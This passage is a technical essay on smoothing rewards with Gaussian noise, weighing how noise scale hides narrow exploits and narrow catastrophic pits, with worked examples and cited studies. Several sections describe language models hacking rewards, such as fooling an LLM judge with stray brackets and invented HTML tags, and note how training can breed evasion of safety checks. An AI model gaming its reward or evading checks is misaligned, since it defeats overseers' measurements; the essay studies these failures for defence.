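If every width on the map halves, both ends of the usable range of σ halve too, so whether a given σ is safe depends on the widths of the exploits and the pits. A designer who knew those widths would already have found the exploits and pits, and could repair the reward directly instead of adding noise. Noise is most useful against exploits that nobody has found, and the widths of those exploits are unknown.

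The highest value of the smoothed reward doesn't show the danger either. In the example, it falls gradually from 7.2 at σ = 2 to 6.9 at σ = 3, with no jump where the policy enters the pit.

In practice, researchers choose σ by how well training works. Dailey and colleagues derive a best value for a simple model of the reward:

σ* = (2s²/tr[Q²])^(1/4).

Here Q is the table of downward curvatures around the current model, tr[Q²] is the sum of their squares, and s is the size of irregularities in the reward that are much finer than the perturbations. The irregularities obscure the differences between good and bad directions if σ is too small, and curvature obscures them if σ is too large. Sun and colleagues likewise found that their method did worse with noise that was too small or too large. None of this involves the width of an exploit or a pit elsewhere on the map, so a scale that trains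 well could fall inside or outside the usable range.

Dailey and colleagues moved a 7-billion-parameter model along a random direction, up to 2σ either way, and measured its accuracy on Sudoku. Much of the variation in accuracy occurred over distances far shorter than a typical perturbation. The model always chose the most probable token, so these irregularities are real features of the reward, even though the formula treats them as noise. Reward landscapes for language models therefore contain structure finer than the usual σ. Most of it is presumably harmless, but a pit of that width would look like any other irregularity.

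### Starting with wide noise and shrinking it

If no single scale is right, training could use several in turn. *Graduated optimisation* starts with a large σ, finds the best point of the smoothed landscape, then reduces σ and continues from that point until σ reaches zero. *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimization by Gaussian Continuation* (Mobahi and Fisher, 2015) proves a bound on how bad the final point can be. The bound can be calculated in advance for a landscape made of Gaussian bumps. Mobahi and Fisher note that the method doesn't generally find the global optimum, though it often finds a better point than ordinary gradient descent.

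On the landscape above, this works well. At σ = 5 the highest smoothed point is the middle of the pit, and the distant exploit is a faint rise that does not attract the policy. When σ drops below 2.6, the centre of the pit becomes a low point in the smoothed reward. The policy moves up to 2.7 units away from the centre, then drifts back as the noise shrinks. It ends 0.43 from the centre with a raw reward of 9.96, the highest on the hill.

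This depends on the policy leaving the pit in time. The sides of a Gaussian pit slope, so even small perturbations reveal which direction leads out. But the hole in Lehman and colleagues' Donut has a flat floor of zero reward. If the noise shrinks too fast there, every perturbed copy of the policy lands on the floor and scores zero, so comparing the copies doesn't reveal which way to move.

Iwakiri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Single Loop Gaussian Homotopy Method for Non-convex Optimization*, found a related problem on the Himmelblau function, a standard two-dimensional minimisation test with four valleys of value zero around a central bump. With a noise scale of 2, the lowest point of the smoothed function lies close to the top of the bump. Graduated optimisation went there first, and after 2,000 steps its value was still 14 or 81, depending on how much it cut the noise at each stage.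 Plain gradient descent, without noise, got almost to zero, as did a method that reduced the noise slightly after every step.

Shrinking the noise also brings back any exploit that is close enough to the summit. If the exploit is five units from the summit instead of a hundred, smoothing at σ = 3 still leaves enough of it to shift the best point 2.2 units towards it. With σ fixed at 1, the policy would stop 0.4 units short of the exploit's centre, still outside the exploit, with a raw reward of 6.6. If σ keeps shrinking to zero, the policy reaches the centre and scores 36. An exploit ten units from the summit is far enough away that the policy does not end up in it.

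In the theory of graduated optimisation, reaching that exploit counts as success. Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz (2015), in *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems*, halve the radius of the noise at each stage and prove that the method comes as close as desired to the global optimum under two conditions. Each time the radius halves, the optimum of the smoothed function may move by at most the new radius. The smoothed function must also be bowl-shaped within three times the current radius of its optimum. The theorem concerns the global optimum of the raw function, which is the exploit itself when a proxy has a tall one. A landscape that met the conditions would therefore lead the policy to the exploit. The method misses the distant exploit in the example only because that landscape violates the conditions.

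Hazan and colleagues had good reason to shrink the noise. When they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, ordinary training often stalled in a narrow valley of the loss. Wide noise smoothed out the valley and let training continue, but when the noise stayed fixed, wider noise gave a worse final result. Starting with wide noise and shrinking it gave faster progress and a much better network than ordinary training. Stopping the schedule early, with some noise left, gives up part of that gain, and a designer still has to choose the final σ.

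Some designers may run such a schedule without meaning to. According to *Using Stochastic Gradient Descent to Smooth Nonconvex Functions* (2023), ordinary training on random batches smooths the loss, by an amount that grows with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. The common practice of lowering the learning rate towards the end of training therefore reduces the smoothing too.

### Letting the program choose

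An algorithm could also adjust σ itself to raise the smoothed reward. Iwakiri and colleagues prove that when a program optimises the position and the noise scale together, the best choice is zero noise at the raw optimum, unless the function is constant. Any noise at the top of the tallest peak lowers the average. Lehman and colleagues mention a similar danger in evolutionary methods that adapt their own mutations, since a solution can become "robust" by making its mutations tiny. Evolution strategies with a fixed σ avoid this.

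A less greedy rule can still favour exploits. One version of Iwakiri and colleagues' method cuts the noise faster where the smoothed function is sharply curved. They tested it by minimising a function with one deep hole. Two fixed schedules passed over the hole and ended near zero, while the adaptive one cut the noise in time to find the bottom, at −56.7. If the function were a reward to be maximised, the hole would be a tall peak, and the same rule would remove the noise just as the policy was passing an exploit.

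More recent work tries to ensure that smoothing never loses the tallest peak. *Global Optimization with A Power-Transformed Objective and Gaussian Smoothing* (2024) transforms the function before averaging, so that high values count for much more. *Probabilistic Smoothing with Ratio-Monotone Transforms for Global Optimization* (2026) credits this approach, with powers or exponentials, with the first guarantee of a global optimum from Gaussian smoothing. If exp(f) replaces the reward f in the example, the exploit beats the hill by a factor of about ten million at σ = 1. Keeping the tallest peak is useful when the objective is correct, but a designer who applies such a method to a flawed proxy may preserve the exploit.

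### Noise that differs by direction

With several parameters, the noise can be larger in some directions than in others. Suppose the exploit has width 0.1 along the first of two parameters and 5 along the second, and the pit has these widths reversed. Noise of scale 1 along the first parameter alone leaves the exploit with 10% of its height and the pit with 98% of its depth. The same noise along both parameters would leave each with about 10%. But if both are narrow along the same parameter and broad along the other, no choice of directions removes the exploit and keeps the pit.

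Starnes, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Anisotropic Gaussian Smoothing for Gradient-based Optimization*, replace σ with a matrix that sets the amount of noise in each direction. They show that such a method can still converge, with a penalty that depends on the size of the noise and how much it changes between steps. They also point out that matrices, unlike values of σ, can't always be ordered from less to more smoothing. With equal noise in all directions, increasing σ is equivalent to smoothing the already smoothed function further. But going between two matrices that smooth mostly in different directions would mean undoing some of the smoothing. A designer would have to search over the shape of the noise as well as its size, and in d dimensions such a matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries.

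Automatic methods shape the noise to help the search. Starnes and colleagues use covariance matrix adaptation, which reshapes the noise according to which perturbations scored well. Near an exploit, the perturbations that score well are the ones that stay on it. *Dynamic Anisotropic Smoothing for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (2024) adapts the shape of the noise until it matches the curvature of the function near its maximum, which makes the estimated slope more accurate. The noise is then smallest in the directions where the peak is narrowest, which is where a designer would want the most noise if the peak were an exploit.

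To aim the noise at exploits, the designer needs other information about where they are narrow. An exploit that fools a judge might depend on the exact wording of a reply, while a real danger might depend on a dose or an amount of money. The designer could then sensibly add noise to the wording and hold the numbers fixed. But this relies on a guess about how the judge fails, and it doesn't remove exploits that involve the numbers.

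### Comparing the raw reward with the average

Another option is to keep both numbers. If the raw reward at a point is far above the average around it, the point is on a narrow peak. If it is far below, the point is in a narrow pit. In the original example at σ = 1:

| Position | Raw reward | Smoothed reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the exploit | 30 | 3.0 | +27 |
| In the pit | −40 | 4.8 | −45 |
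| On the hill, 2.3 from the pit | 9.0 | 8.5 | +0.5 |

The sign shows which kind of feature it is, which the average alone can't show. The comparison also helps when the noise is too large. At σ = 3 the smoothed reward in the pit is 6.9, which looks safe, but a single test without noise returns −40. Dailey and colleagues already score the unperturbed model at every training step, which adds one evaluation to the thirty the method already needs.

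Researchers have used the same idea to detect manipulated images. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) compares a classifier's predictions for an image and for a filtered version, and treats a large disagreement as suspicious. In *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) smooth each image by an amount that depends on how varied its pixels are, then check whether its label changes. They tested the detector on more than 20,000 manipulated images without giving it any knowledge of the attacks. A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), reports that the method detects one simple attack well but has the drawback of needing the manipulations to be very small.

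Rewards have the same limitation. An exploit of width 1 has a raw reward of 30 and an average of 28.7 at σ = 0.3, so comparing the two would miss it at that scale. Measuring at several scales helps, and it can also give the designer the missing widths. If a Gaussian bump keeps half its height at σ = 0.1, it could have width 0.1 in two directions or width 0.26 in ten. At σ = 0.3 the first would keep 10% of its height and the second 1.4%, so a second measurement tells them apart. Real features aren't exactly Gaussian, but even a rough width would rule out many noise scales.

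If the parent scores far above the average of its perturbed copies, that doesn't prove anything is wrong. Honest skill can also be narrow, as Dailey and colleagues found in their Sudoku runs. In their model, the average copy at the best noise scale scores s√(r/2) below the parent, where s is the size of the fine irregularities and r is the effective number of curved directions. With 200 such directions, the gap is 10s even without an exploit. A detector therefore needs a baseline from models known to be honest, and a person still has to read the flagged outputs and decide whether anything is wrong.

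The comparison also reveals the pit only when the policy is close to it. At a distance of 2.3, the difference is only +0.5, which doesn't indicate a pit nearby. The scores of individual perturbed copies are more informative. At σ = 1, about 1% of the copies land within two pit widths of the centre, where the raw reward is between about 3 and −40. With thirty copies per step, this happens roughly once every three steps, so a program that logged its worst copies could report the pit long before the policy came near it. In a hundred dimensions, the log would not show the pit, because at a usable noise scale almost no copy would land that close to the centre.

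## How defenders of noise answer the problem

A designer who can't tell how wide the exploits and pits are may still have good reasons to use noise. Real pits may be rare, the noise may keep the policy away from them, or another part of the system may catch them. Researchers have argued in print that sharp features of a reward are usually errors, and that regularised policies can withstand worst-case changes in reward. Three other defences are reconstructions from examples and assumptions that users of noise already accept. They are that noise creates a safety margin, that the average is the right value for an agent that acts noisily, and that smoothing only has to deal with exploits.

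### Sharp features are mostly errors

If real rewards change gradually, a sudden jump in the proxy is probably a mistake, and flattening it loses nothing. Ackermann and colleagues make this argument explicitly and support it with a proof and experiments. Their method penalises the slope of the reward instead of averaging over random perturbations, but it also steers training towards flat regions. They maximise

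J(φ) − λ‖∇J(φ)‖².

Here J(φ) is the average proxy reward of a model with parameters φ, ∇J is the list of J's slopes in each parameter, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

The proof has three steps. First, the penalty steers training towards flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters barely lower the average reward. Second, a model at a flat maximum rarely produces a *sharp pair*, which is two replies within a distance δ whose proxy rewards differ by more than K. Third, the proxy is wrong about at least one reply in every sharp pair, because the proof assumes that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, so the true rewards of the two replies can differ by at most Lδ.

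The third step also gives a minimum size for the error. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of choices between two options, a person prefers the first reply with probability g(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the difference in true reward. The proxy predicts these choices with some loss, which exceeds the loss of the true reward by at least

2(g(K) − g(Lδ))² · P,

where P is the probability that two replies sampled from the model form a sharp pair. If K is 2, Lδ is 0.1 and 5% of pairs are sharp, the excess is at least 0.013.

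To apply the penalty, the program computes the slope, moves the parameters a short way along it, computes the slope again and uses the difference. On one mathematics task, this raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered because generating the replies took 7.4 seconds.

The table gives some of the results for Qwen 2.5 models. The instruction-following figures are how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the trained model's reply to a reference reply, and the GSM8K figures are the share of correct answers.

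| Task and source of the reward | Parameters | No penalty | KL penalty | Slope penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, trained reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instruction following, trained reward model | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, fixed rule | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, language model as judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
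| GSM8K, language model as judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 37.5% of the GSM8K questions correctly before training. Training it against the judge without a penalty cut this to 1.9%. Models learned to fool the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags, and the slope of the reward rose as the hacking began. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune either penalty's weight for the mathematics tasks, and the larger model's results on these tasks apparently come from single runs.

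They also measured sharpness directly while training a model to summarise Reddit posts. At each checkpoint they perturbed the parameters 32 times and recorded the largest drop in reward. Sharpness, slope and the proxy's error tended to fall together late in each phase of training. This is good evidence that sharpness and error are correlated on ordinary tasks, where few true rewards have cliffs.

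The overdose one keystroke from a correct dose violates the assumption about the true reward. If the correct instruction has a true reward of 1 and the overdose −1,000, an accurate proxy would show the same drop, so the two would form a sharp pair. With a small L, the proof would then imply that this accurate proxy is wrong. Making L large enough to allow the drop limits the proof to jumps bigger than about 1,000, so it no longer covers ordinary exploits.

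Another limit of the proof is that, although sharp pairs imply errors, flat regions can contain errors too. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown whether their method avoids flat but wrong regions, and warn that it could even favour them, though they saw no such case in their experiments.

A slope penalty keeps an approaching policy out of a recorded pit better than averaging does, because the steep walls repel the policy. But the slope is zero at the bottom, and in one dimension a policy there will stay if the curvature exceeds 1/(2λ). A pit of depth 50 and width 0.1 has a curvature of 5,000, so any λ above 0.0001 would trap a policy that started at the bottom.

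*Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*, a post on LessWrong, makes a similar argument about language. Using a few words more often should not greatly improve a text, so a word that brings a sudden jump in reward probably exploits a flaw in the scoring. Its method lowers the probability of the most likely next word if that word's estimated value is far above that of a randomly sampled word.

To test it, the author trained 100 copies of GPT-2 small, a very small language model, to continue the phrase "Of the existential philosophers,", half of them with the new method. A sentiment classifier usually scored the texts between −0.5 and 0.5, but any text containing "Nietzsche" scored 1.0. The word appeared in 85% of texts after ordinary training and in 26% with the new method. Without the bonus for "Nietzsche", the two groups scored about the same. One commenter worried that the test suited the method too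 well, since the hack was a single word and the method penalises single words.

The author also compared models trained on a hackable reward with models trained on an unhackable one, by moving their parameters in the direction of sharpest curvature. Small moves gave similar results for both groups, but larger moves showed the hacking models on something like a mountain and the others on small hills. Because the author chose the direction for its curvature, the comparison doesn't show how random noise would affect the hacks.

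Other commenters questioned the link between sharpness and hacking. One imagined a pilot landing on an aircraft carrier, where a good landing earns 100 points, a crash loses 1,000 and ejecting over the sea earns nothing. Trying to land is a sharp policy for a pilot who needs ten seconds to react, because a late mistake means a crash, but it is a flat policy for a pilot who reacts in a tenth of a second. A capable agent might likewise recover from its mistakes while cheating. It could also search more policies, which would make it more likely to find a flat hack even if 99% of hacks are sharp.

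That objection seems strong because it means evidence from small models may not carry over to better ones. A hack that is narrow for GPT-2 could be broad for a model that detects when its first attempt has failed.

### Noise keeps the agent away from the edge

In a well-known example from Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, noise makes an agent more careful. The agent crosses a four-row, twelve-column grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, and the ten squares between those corners are a cliff. Each step earns a reward of −1, while stepping off the cliff earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route runs along the cliff's edge and takes 13 steps, while a route one row further away takes 15.

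The agent usually takes the action it considers best, but with probability ε (here a number, not a random vector) it picks one of the four directions at random. At ε = 0.1, it has a 2.5% chance of stepping off the cliff from each square along the edge, so an agent that follows the edge falls on roughly a quarter of its attempts.

Sutton and Barto use the grid to compare two ways of learning Q(s, a), the estimated value of taking action a in situation s. After receiving a reward r and arriving in a new situation s′, each method moves its estimate towards a different target:

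- **SARSA:** r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, including any random one.
- **Q-learning:** r + γ max Q(s′, a), where the maximum assumes that the agent takes the best action next.

In the cliff-walking problem, SARSA learns the value of walking near the cliff while sometimes moving at random, so it takes a longer route away from the edge. Q-learning learns the value of walking there without mistakes, so it follows the edge and keeps falling during training. Zhong ran both methods in *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem* and found that SARSA reduced the risk but took more steps.

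The example supports smoothing because it suggests that averaging over noise creates a margin around dangers. Gaussian noise has the same effect near a wide cliff, where a policy that climbs the exact average reward stops a few σ from the edge.

But the margin disappears when the noise does. According to *Temporal Difference Learning*, an online tutorial, the two methods find the same route if ε is zero. A rough calculation suggests that the margin goes even earlier. Moving one row away from the cliff costs two extra steps. Along the edge, the agent passes ten dangerous squares and falls from each with probability ε/4, at a cost of about 107 including the steps it must repeat. The detour is worthwhile only if

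10 × (ε/4) × 107 > 2,

so ε must be above about 0.75%. A designer who gradually reduces exploration to that level would lead SARSA back to the edge.

That does no harm in this grid, because an agent that never moves at random never slips. It matters if something else, such as wind, a worn motor or an unusual request, can push the agent after training, because the margin depends on noise that the designer has removed.

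The cliff is also easy to detect with noise, because it runs along almost the whole route. If it were one square long, the detour would be worthwhile only for ε above about 7.5%. A pit that is narrow in many directions is even harder to detect, because hardly any of the random perturbations land in it.

SARSA also needs a reward that penalizes the fall, and it learns about the cliff by falling off it, which is acceptable in a simulation but not in a hospital.

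Caution also has a drawback. UBC's lecture slides *CPSC 422, Lecture 10* (2021) describe a smaller grid in which the agent takes its preferred action 80% of the time. SARSA learns to move right first, away from a square where it might lose 100 points. Its estimate for that move is 6.8, whereas Q-learning's estimate for its own preferred first move is 19.1. Both estimates are accurate, but Q-learning's applies only if the agent will stop exploring, while SARSA's accounts for continued exploration.

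### The average is right for an agent that keeps the noise

Averaging doesn't distort the reward for an agent that will always act with noise. If a robot makes a random error in every movement, the expected reward of an intended movement is the average over those errors, and the smoothed landscape shows this average. Likewise, the average in Lehman and colleagues' Donut was accurate for the perturbed policies.

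Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, define the quantities that this defence needs. Let J_D(θ) be the expected return of a policy with parameters θ and no noise. If the agent perturbs its parameters afresh at the start of each run, its expected return is

J_P(θ) = E[J_D(θ + σε)],

where ε is again a random vector. This is the smoothed reward that evolution strategies maximise. An agent that goes on drawing perturbations in the same way after training will earn exactly J_P on average.

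Maximising an average is *risk-neutral*. It treats a certain loss of 1 point and a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000 as equally bad. A defender can reply that this is correct if the reward measures harm properly, because a disaster worse than a thousand 1-point losses should then have a penalty of more than 1,000 points. That reply is sound in principle, but a pass-or-fail reward gives every failure the same penalty.

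How often the system draws its noise also matters. Suppose that 0.1% of perturbed models give dangerous advice. If a company draws a new perturbation for every conversation, about one conversation in a thousand includes dangerous advice. If it draws one perturbation and serves everyone with that model, there is a 0.1% chance that every conversation does. Both arrangements have the same average, but the second could harm all users at once.

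Many systems use noise only during training. Montenegro and colleagues describe it as common practice to switch the noise off afterwards, because policies that act at random typically fail to meet the standards of reliability, safety and traceability for self-driving cars, industrial plants and robots.

After the switch, the system earns J_D instead of J_P. Montenegro and colleagues study when training with noise still leads to the best noiseless policy. Less noise brings the two objectives closer together, but it can slow learning and leave the policy stuck on a poor local optimum. Their analysis assumes, among other things, that the reward changes by at most a fixed amount per unit change in the action, and the action by at most a fixed amount per unit change in the parameters.

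If J_D changes by at most M per unit of distance between parameter settings, its gap from J_P is at most about Mσ√d, as for any smoothed reward. This theorem still holds when there is a narrow pit, but the pit makes M so large that the bound offers no protection. For the one-dimensional pit of depth 50 at the top of the hill, M is about 300, so at σ = 3 the bound allows a gap of about 900, while the actual gap at the centre is 47.

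The defence is stronger for language models in one way, because a chatbot that samples its words keeps some noise after training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that random policies remain central in language modelling and alignment, while deterministic ones can be efficient in robotics.

But the noise in deployment has to be the same as the noise in training. Qiu and colleagues trained their models with noise in the parameters and none in the choice of tokens, and a company might well deploy them with fixed parameters and randomly sampled tokens.

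Even when a model samples tokens both in training and in use, the amount of randomness may differ. Developers control it with a setting called *temperature*, and Ackermann and colleagues trained at 0.7. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the most probable token has a 90% chance and a dangerous one has a one in 1,000 chance. At 0.7, the dangerous token's chance is about one in 17,000. A model trained at 0.7 and used at 1 would produce it about 17 times as often in use as in the samples over which training averaged the reward.

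### Regularised policies withstand some worst-case rewards

Many training methods give a policy a bonus for staying random, or a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. One such bonus rewards *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that the best policy under this bonus is also the best policy against an imagined adversary who can change the reward within certain limits. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to KL penalties and other regularisers. If training already protects a policy against such an adversary, perhaps a hidden region of very low reward can do it little harm.

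The derivation is short for a single decision. Let π(a) be the probability that the policy chooses action a, π₀(a) the probability under the reference policy, and β the weight of the KL penalty. Training maximises

E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀).

The adversary subtracts an amount Δr(a) from the reward of each action. A negative amount is an increase. The changes must satisfy

Σ π₀(a)·exp(Δr(a)/β) ≤ 1.

Because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average,

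E_π[Δr] − β·KL(π‖π₀) = β·E_π[log(π₀·exp(Δr/β)/π)] ≤ β·log Σ π₀·exp(Δr/β) ≤ 0.

The adversary can lower the expected reward by at most β·KL(π‖π₀), and it reaches this bound with Δr(a) = β·log(π(a)/π₀(a)). The regularised objective is therefore the expected reward after the adversary's worst permitted change to the reward.

Brekelmans and colleagues give an example with two actions worth 1.1 and 0.8. If the reference policy picks each half the time and β is 1, the best regularised policy picks the better action 57% of the time. The adversary then lowers that action's reward by 0.14 and raises the other's by 0.16, so both are worth 0.96 and the agent has no reason to prefer either.

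A defender can apply the same algebra to plain averaging over actions. If the noise is Gaussian with a fixed σ and the reference policy is uniform over a wide range, the KL penalty is the same wherever the policy centres its noise. The penalty then doesn't affect which centre is best, so maximising the average reward also maximises the guaranteed reward.

The adversary cannot lower the reward of one action and change nothing else, because any such cut, however small, pushes the sum in the constraint above 1. It must also raise the reward somewhere else in the same situation. A hidden danger lowers the reward without any such increase, so the guarantee does not cover it, whether the drop is small or large.

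The cut to an action's reward must stay below β·log(1/π₀(a)), even if rewards elsewhere increase without limit. Suppose that β is 1 and the pit is 0.1 wide in a range of 20, so the reference policy lands in it 0.5% of the time. The pit can then be at most 5.3 deep. For a pit 50 deep, that chance would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻²². A larger β allows deeper pits but also subtracts more from the guaranteed reward.

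A policy that rarely chooses the dangerous action may still earn more than the guaranteed amount, but only because the guarantee also applies to an average.

The entropy version covers even less. Brekelmans and colleagues show that with a finite set of actions, its worst-case changes never lower any action's reward. Eysenbach and Levine themselves note that the policy is not robust with respect to the reward on which it was trained. If the analysis uses the KL penalty instead, the adversary can lower some rewards while raising others.

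Experiments show that training with an entropy bonus helps against moderate changes. Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot to put a peg in a hole, then searched for the most harmful shift in the hole's position. With small shifts, the robot succeeded almost every time, whether or not it was trained with the bonus. At 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the robot trained with the bonus succeeded, because it had learned many routes to the hole. With larger shifts, both failed. In other tests, only policies trained with a fairly large bonus were robust.

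Another of their tests shows why an entropy bonus can be safer than fixed noise. An agent had to cross a plane with some heavily penalized areas. With the bonus, it learned to move precisely near those areas and more randomly once it had passed them. When the researchers instead added the same amount of Gaussian noise everywhere to an ordinary policy, the agent could get around a new obstacle but sometimes entered the penalized areas. Unlike a fixed σ, the bonus allows the policy to learn to be more random where randomness does less harm, but only if the reward reflects the danger and the agent encounters it.

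An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), proves that for any collection of possible rewards, including ones with deep pits, there is some reward for which entropy-regularised training finds the best worst-case policy. The proof takes that policy, π*, and sets the reward to log π*(a). So regularisation can protect against a pit, but the designer has to solve the worst-case problem before constructing the right reward.

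### Something else catches the dangers

Smoothing could be used against exploits, with hard limits, output filters or human reviewers guarding against narrow catastrophes. Ackermann and colleagues come closest to this view in print, advising users of their method to monitor independently for other kinds of reward hacking. This defence accepts that averaging can hide narrow catastrophes, so it is consistent with the algebra.

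The division works well for some dangers. A program can compare every dose in a set of instructions with a table of safe limits. It will reject 20 mg where the limit is 2 mg, whatever noise scale the designers used in training. Writing such a table is much easier than writing a complete measure of good instructions.

The check has to examine the system's actual behaviour, without the training noise. If it tests 30 perturbed copies and takes the most common verdict, it can miss a danger that affects only the unperturbed model. The verdict also has to stay out of the average. If a failed check only subtracts points from the reward before smoothing, it adds another low score, which the good scores around it can outweigh.

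A hard limit avoids that problem, but the smoothed reward may then push the policy up against the limit. In the earlier example of a pit of depth 50 at the top of the hill, with σ = 3, the smoothed reward is highest in the middle of the pit. If a check forbids every position with a negative raw reward, the permitted position with the highest smoothed reward is 0.18 from the centre, where the raw reward is about zero. If the check places that boundary 0.1 too close to the centre, the policy moves in to 0.08, where the raw reward is about −27.

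The limit therefore needs its own margin. Requiring a raw reward of at least 9 would keep the policy 0.28 from the centre, and the same error of 0.1 would then move it to 0.18, where the raw reward is still about zero. The designer can choose this margin without knowing the pit's width, but only if the check can measure the raw reward accurately.

Many dangers are harder to check than a dose. A designer might use a learned model to judge whether advice is manipulative or a plan is harmful, but such a model has its own flaws. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs of replies, each with a good reply and one that hacked the reward. The pairs covered 13 kinds of hacking, and the models failed severely on some kinds. A check with an acceptable average error rate could therefore miss nearly every case of one particular danger.

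Training can make those gaps matter more. Suppose a check catches 99% of a policy's dangerous replies, and the remaining 1% share some feature that lets them pass. If training penalizes every reply the check catches, the policy will gradually stop producing those, and the dangerous replies that remain will be mostly the ones it misses. The check's miss rate could then approach 100%, even though the check itself hasn't changed.

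For that reason, developers need at least one check that plays no part in training. They can use it to decide whether to deploy the finished system, or to block individual outputs. But if they keep retraining until a version passes, they will eventually select for systems that exploit gaps in that check as well.

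## Replacing the average with a minimum, a quantile or a penalty on variation

Designers can also change how training combines the scores of perturbed copies. The mean shrinks narrow peaks and narrow pits in the same way, because flipping the reward's sign before averaging gives the same result as flipping it afterwards. Most other aggregation rules lack this symmetry. Taking the lowest reward in a neighbourhood, for example, removes a narrow exploit but keeps a narrow pit at its full depth. Such rules need extra computation and often make the policy too cautious, and they protect against a pit only if training samples it.

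### The lowest reward nearby

The simplest alternative scores each point by the worst reward within a radius ρ:

f_min(x) = min f(x + u), over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ ρ.

Negating the reward turns the minimum into a maximum, which is a different rule, so peaks and pits no longer have to shrink together.

The one-dimensional landscape from earlier has a broad hill of height 10, a distant exploit of height 30 and a pit of depth 50 at the hill's summit. The exploit and the pit are both 0.1 wide. If each point is scored by the lowest reward within 0.3 of it, the exploit's score falls from 30 to about 0.3, which is the reward 0.3 from its centre. The pit's score stays at −40, but that score now extends to every point within 0.3 of the pit's centre. The best position is 0.64 from the pit's centre, where the raw reward is 9.92.

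Any radius above about 0.15 removes the exploit here, and no radius hides the pit. With a radius of 3, the policy stays 3.2 units from the pit and earns 8.1, whereas averaging with a noise scale of 3 put it in the middle of the pit. But too large a radius reduces the reward. At a radius of 10, the policy moves 10 units down the hill and earns about 1.3.

The minimum depends less on the number of dimensions than the mean does. At the top of a Gaussian peak of height A, the minimum within distance ρ is A·exp(−ρ²/(2w²)), where w is the peak's narrowest width. One narrow direction is enough to remove the peak, however many broad ones there are. This also applies to honest skill, so a policy that solves Sudoku puzzles well but fails after one particular small change to its parameters would get the score of the failure.

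The minimum is hard to find. In many dimensions, random copies rarely land in a small pit, so the lowest reward among thirty copies is usually well above the true minimum. Programs therefore search for the minimum, usually by following the slope downhill.

### Training image generators on the lowest nearby score

RSA-FT, the method in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, does this with a single step. It trains programs that turn a text prompt into a picture, using a reward model r that predicts which pictures people prefer. The approximation is

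min r(x + u) ≈ r(x − ρ∇r(x)/‖∇r(x)‖).

The program computes the slope of the reward at the picture x, moves the picture a distance ρ in the direction that lowers the reward fastest, and trains on the score there. Each update also shifts the generator's weights in the same way, so the picture comes from a slightly worse generator. For a small ρ, the score at the moved picture is close to r(x) − ρ‖∇r(x)‖, so the method is related to the slope penalty of Ackermann and colleagues.

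To test whether sharpness is associated with reward hacking, the researchers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the reward model HPSv2. During training, they measured how far the reward dropped within a small radius of the generated pictures and compared this drop with the scores from two other reward models. When the drop was larger, the other scores tended to be lower, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. These correlations are only indirect evidence about what people prefer, because PickScore and ImageReward are also models.

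The table shows one of the larger improvements. AlignProp is an existing training method to which the researchers added RSA-FT.

| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | HPSv2.1 (the training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

AlignProp alone raised the training reward but lowered PickScore, a mild sign of reward hacking. With RSA-FT all three scores rose, the training reward most of all. The method evidently did more than steer the generator away from false peaks, and seems to have improved the optimisation itself.

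Gains were smaller for stronger training methods. With one of them, DRTune, perturbing only the weights slightly lowered the training reward and PickScore, and combining both perturbations did best. Seventeen people compared pictures, but *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* treats their judgements only as supporting evidence because the group was small. The researchers chose the minimum over Gaussian averaging for efficiency and did not compare the two. They also did not test whether the method preserves a rare, severe penalty.

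On the one-dimensional landscape, a single downhill step can miss the lowest nearby reward. Starting half a unit from the pit's centre, the lowest reward within 0.3 is 3.2. But the slope at the starting point comes almost entirely from the hill, which falls gently away from the pit, so the step moves away from the pit and finds a reward of 9.87.

RSA-FT does worse when the policy starts inside the pit. From 0.2 units right of the centre, a downhill step of 0.3 crosses the bottom to the left wall, where the reward rises to the left. RSA-FT applies that slope to the original position, which moves the policy left, deeper into the pit. Using the exact minimum would not move the policy out either, because it equals −40 everywhere within 0.3 of the centre and so has no slope there. A smaller radius avoids crossing the bottom, and several searches from different starting points would find more pits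 but require more computation.

### Restoring the pit to its width

Image processing has a remedy for the widening. An operation called *opening* takes the minimum over a neighbourhood and then the maximum of the result over a neighbourhood of the same size:

f_open(x) = max f_min(x + v), over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ ρ.

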